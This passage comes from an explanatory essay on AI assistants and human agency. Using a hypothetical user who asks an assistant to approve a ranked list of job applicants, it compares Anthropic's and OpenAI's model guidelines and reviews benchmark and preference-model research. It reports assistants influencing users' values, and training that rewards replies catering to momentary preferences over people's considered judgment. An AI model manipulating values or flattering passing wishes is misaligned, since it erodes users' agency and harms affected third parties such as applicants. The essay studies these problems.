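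Other passages describe something close to the reply that asks once and then complies. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it that way. They want Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing, but warn against paternalism, moralising and assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They also want Claude to consider the interests of people who aren't giving it instructions, which would include Nadia's applicants.

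OpenAI published the latest version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the Model Spec's five core values is human agency, which means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". Another is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as helping people pursue what matters to them.

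Anthropic's test therefore concerns what a person would approve of, while OpenAI's value of agency concerns what she can do. The table compares how much each phrase helps an assistant find the right reply to Nadia.

| Diagnosis | Anthropic: reliance she would endorse on reflection | OpenAI: strengthening her ability to choose and act |
|---|---|---|
| **Akrasia** | Covered, since she already disapproves | Covered, since she needs help to act on her judgment |
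| **Broken resolution** | Covered if she would still approve of the resolution | Covered if the model knows about the resolution |
| **Passing shift** | Covered, since she will disapprove by morning | Unclear, since approving the list is also her choice |
| **Lasting shift** | Unclear, since she may go on approving | Covered if she has lost the ability to judge applications |
| **Reasonable change** | Covered, and the reliance is acceptable | Unclear if her skill fades as a result |
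| **Outside pressure** | Unclear, since she endorses her choice but not the situation | Missed, since she lacks options rather than ability |

The two phrases differ most over the lasting shift. Nadia will endorse her reliance on the AI if she reflects for ten minutes in December, but she may not if she first gets back into practice and studies its mistakes. Anthropic's wording doesn't specify how much reflection is enough. Under OpenAI's wording, there can be a problem even if she is content, because she is less able to choose for herself than she was in January. But there could also be a problem in the case where Nadia tested the AI, if her skill later faded. *Who's in Charge?* offers a narrower test, counting the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, or to judge and act in line with her values.

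OpenAI's new guidance on context may matter more to Nadia than the value of agency does, because a model can't remind her of a resolution it has no record of. Newsroom America reports that a new subsection explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. With such memories, a model could detect that a request conflicts with something she said months ago. It would still have to infer whether the old statement or the new request better reflects what she wants.

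Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a later instruction replaced a conflicting earlier one from the same person. This rule suits someone who has reasonably changed her mind, but it does little to protect a resolution. If Nadia had asked in January for a lock on the ranking, "just approve them all" would have cancelled it. When it was unclear whether a user had changed the subject, the model was to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, but Nadia's request isn't unclear in that way. The October 2026 version updates the account of which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts.

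OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two other additions that bear on gradual handovers. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that a model should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, as a consultant does under a contract. But the agreement may be implicit, and a handover can consist entirely of implicit agreements. Each time Nadia accepted a ranking or skipped an application, she could seem to agree to a slightly larger role for the AI. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section discouraging behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. That might protect the teenagers who kept reinstalling companion apps, but Nadia relies on her assistant for work rather than company.

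These documents may not guide a model well in hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult. Nadia's request is difficult because respect for her wishes and concern for her agency may call for different replies. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

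### How models behave and what training rewards

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested how far AI assistants support human agency. It used language models to simulate and check users' requests and to evaluate the assistants' replies on six kinds of behaviour. It found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between companies and between behaviours. Anthropic's models supported agency the most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation.

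An assistant could be good at handing decisions back to people and still influence the values they use to make them. This would be awkward for Nadia if her change of view is lasting, because a good reply would then show her what she used to think without pushing her towards either view. A single score averaged over both behaviours would hide the assistant's influence on her values.

The researchers also found that support for agency didn't consistently increase as models became more capable or better trained to follow instructions. Models in use in late 2026 are newer than those tested, so the scores may be out of date, but the finding is a reason not to assume that more capable models will support agency better. A model that follows instructions perfectly would approve the list, but it could do so without knowing when to mention the close calls first.

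Part of the difficulty may lie in training. Developers have commonly used scores from a preference model, which predicts which replies people prefer, to reward an assistant during further training. *Who's in Charge?* tested whether such a model would discourage disempowering replies by comparing its scores, on artificial prompts, for replies with more and less potential for disempowerment. Although the model had been explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it didn't reliably discourage disempowerment and sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

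The researchers suggest that this may reflect a weakness of training on short-term preferences or a robust human desire to defer. These explanations call for different responses. If people prefer the disempowering reply only in the moment, training on that preference rewards the assistant for catering to their weakness of will. If they would still prefer it after careful thought, at least some of those replies give them what they want. Users also gave high approval ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them, and either explanation could account for those ratings.

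The invented costs show how the first problem could arise. Suppose Nadia rates the assistant's reply as soon as she sees it. She notices the 1-point cost of being interrupted if the assistant asks about the close calls, but no cost if it silently approves the list. Her rating leaves out the harm of an unread list because that harm comes later and falls partly on the applicants. A preference model trained on many such ratings would score silent approval higher, even though asking has the lower expected cost in the example.

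Developers also train on material generated from documents like Anthropic's constitution, which could counteract this pressure. Collecting ratings later might also help. If Nadia rated each reply the next morning, she would probably give lower ratings to those she had approved against her judgment or during a passing shift. Delayed ratings would help less with a lasting shift, because by December she would still approve of the silent replies the next morning, and the preference model would learn to score them as if she had wanted them all along.
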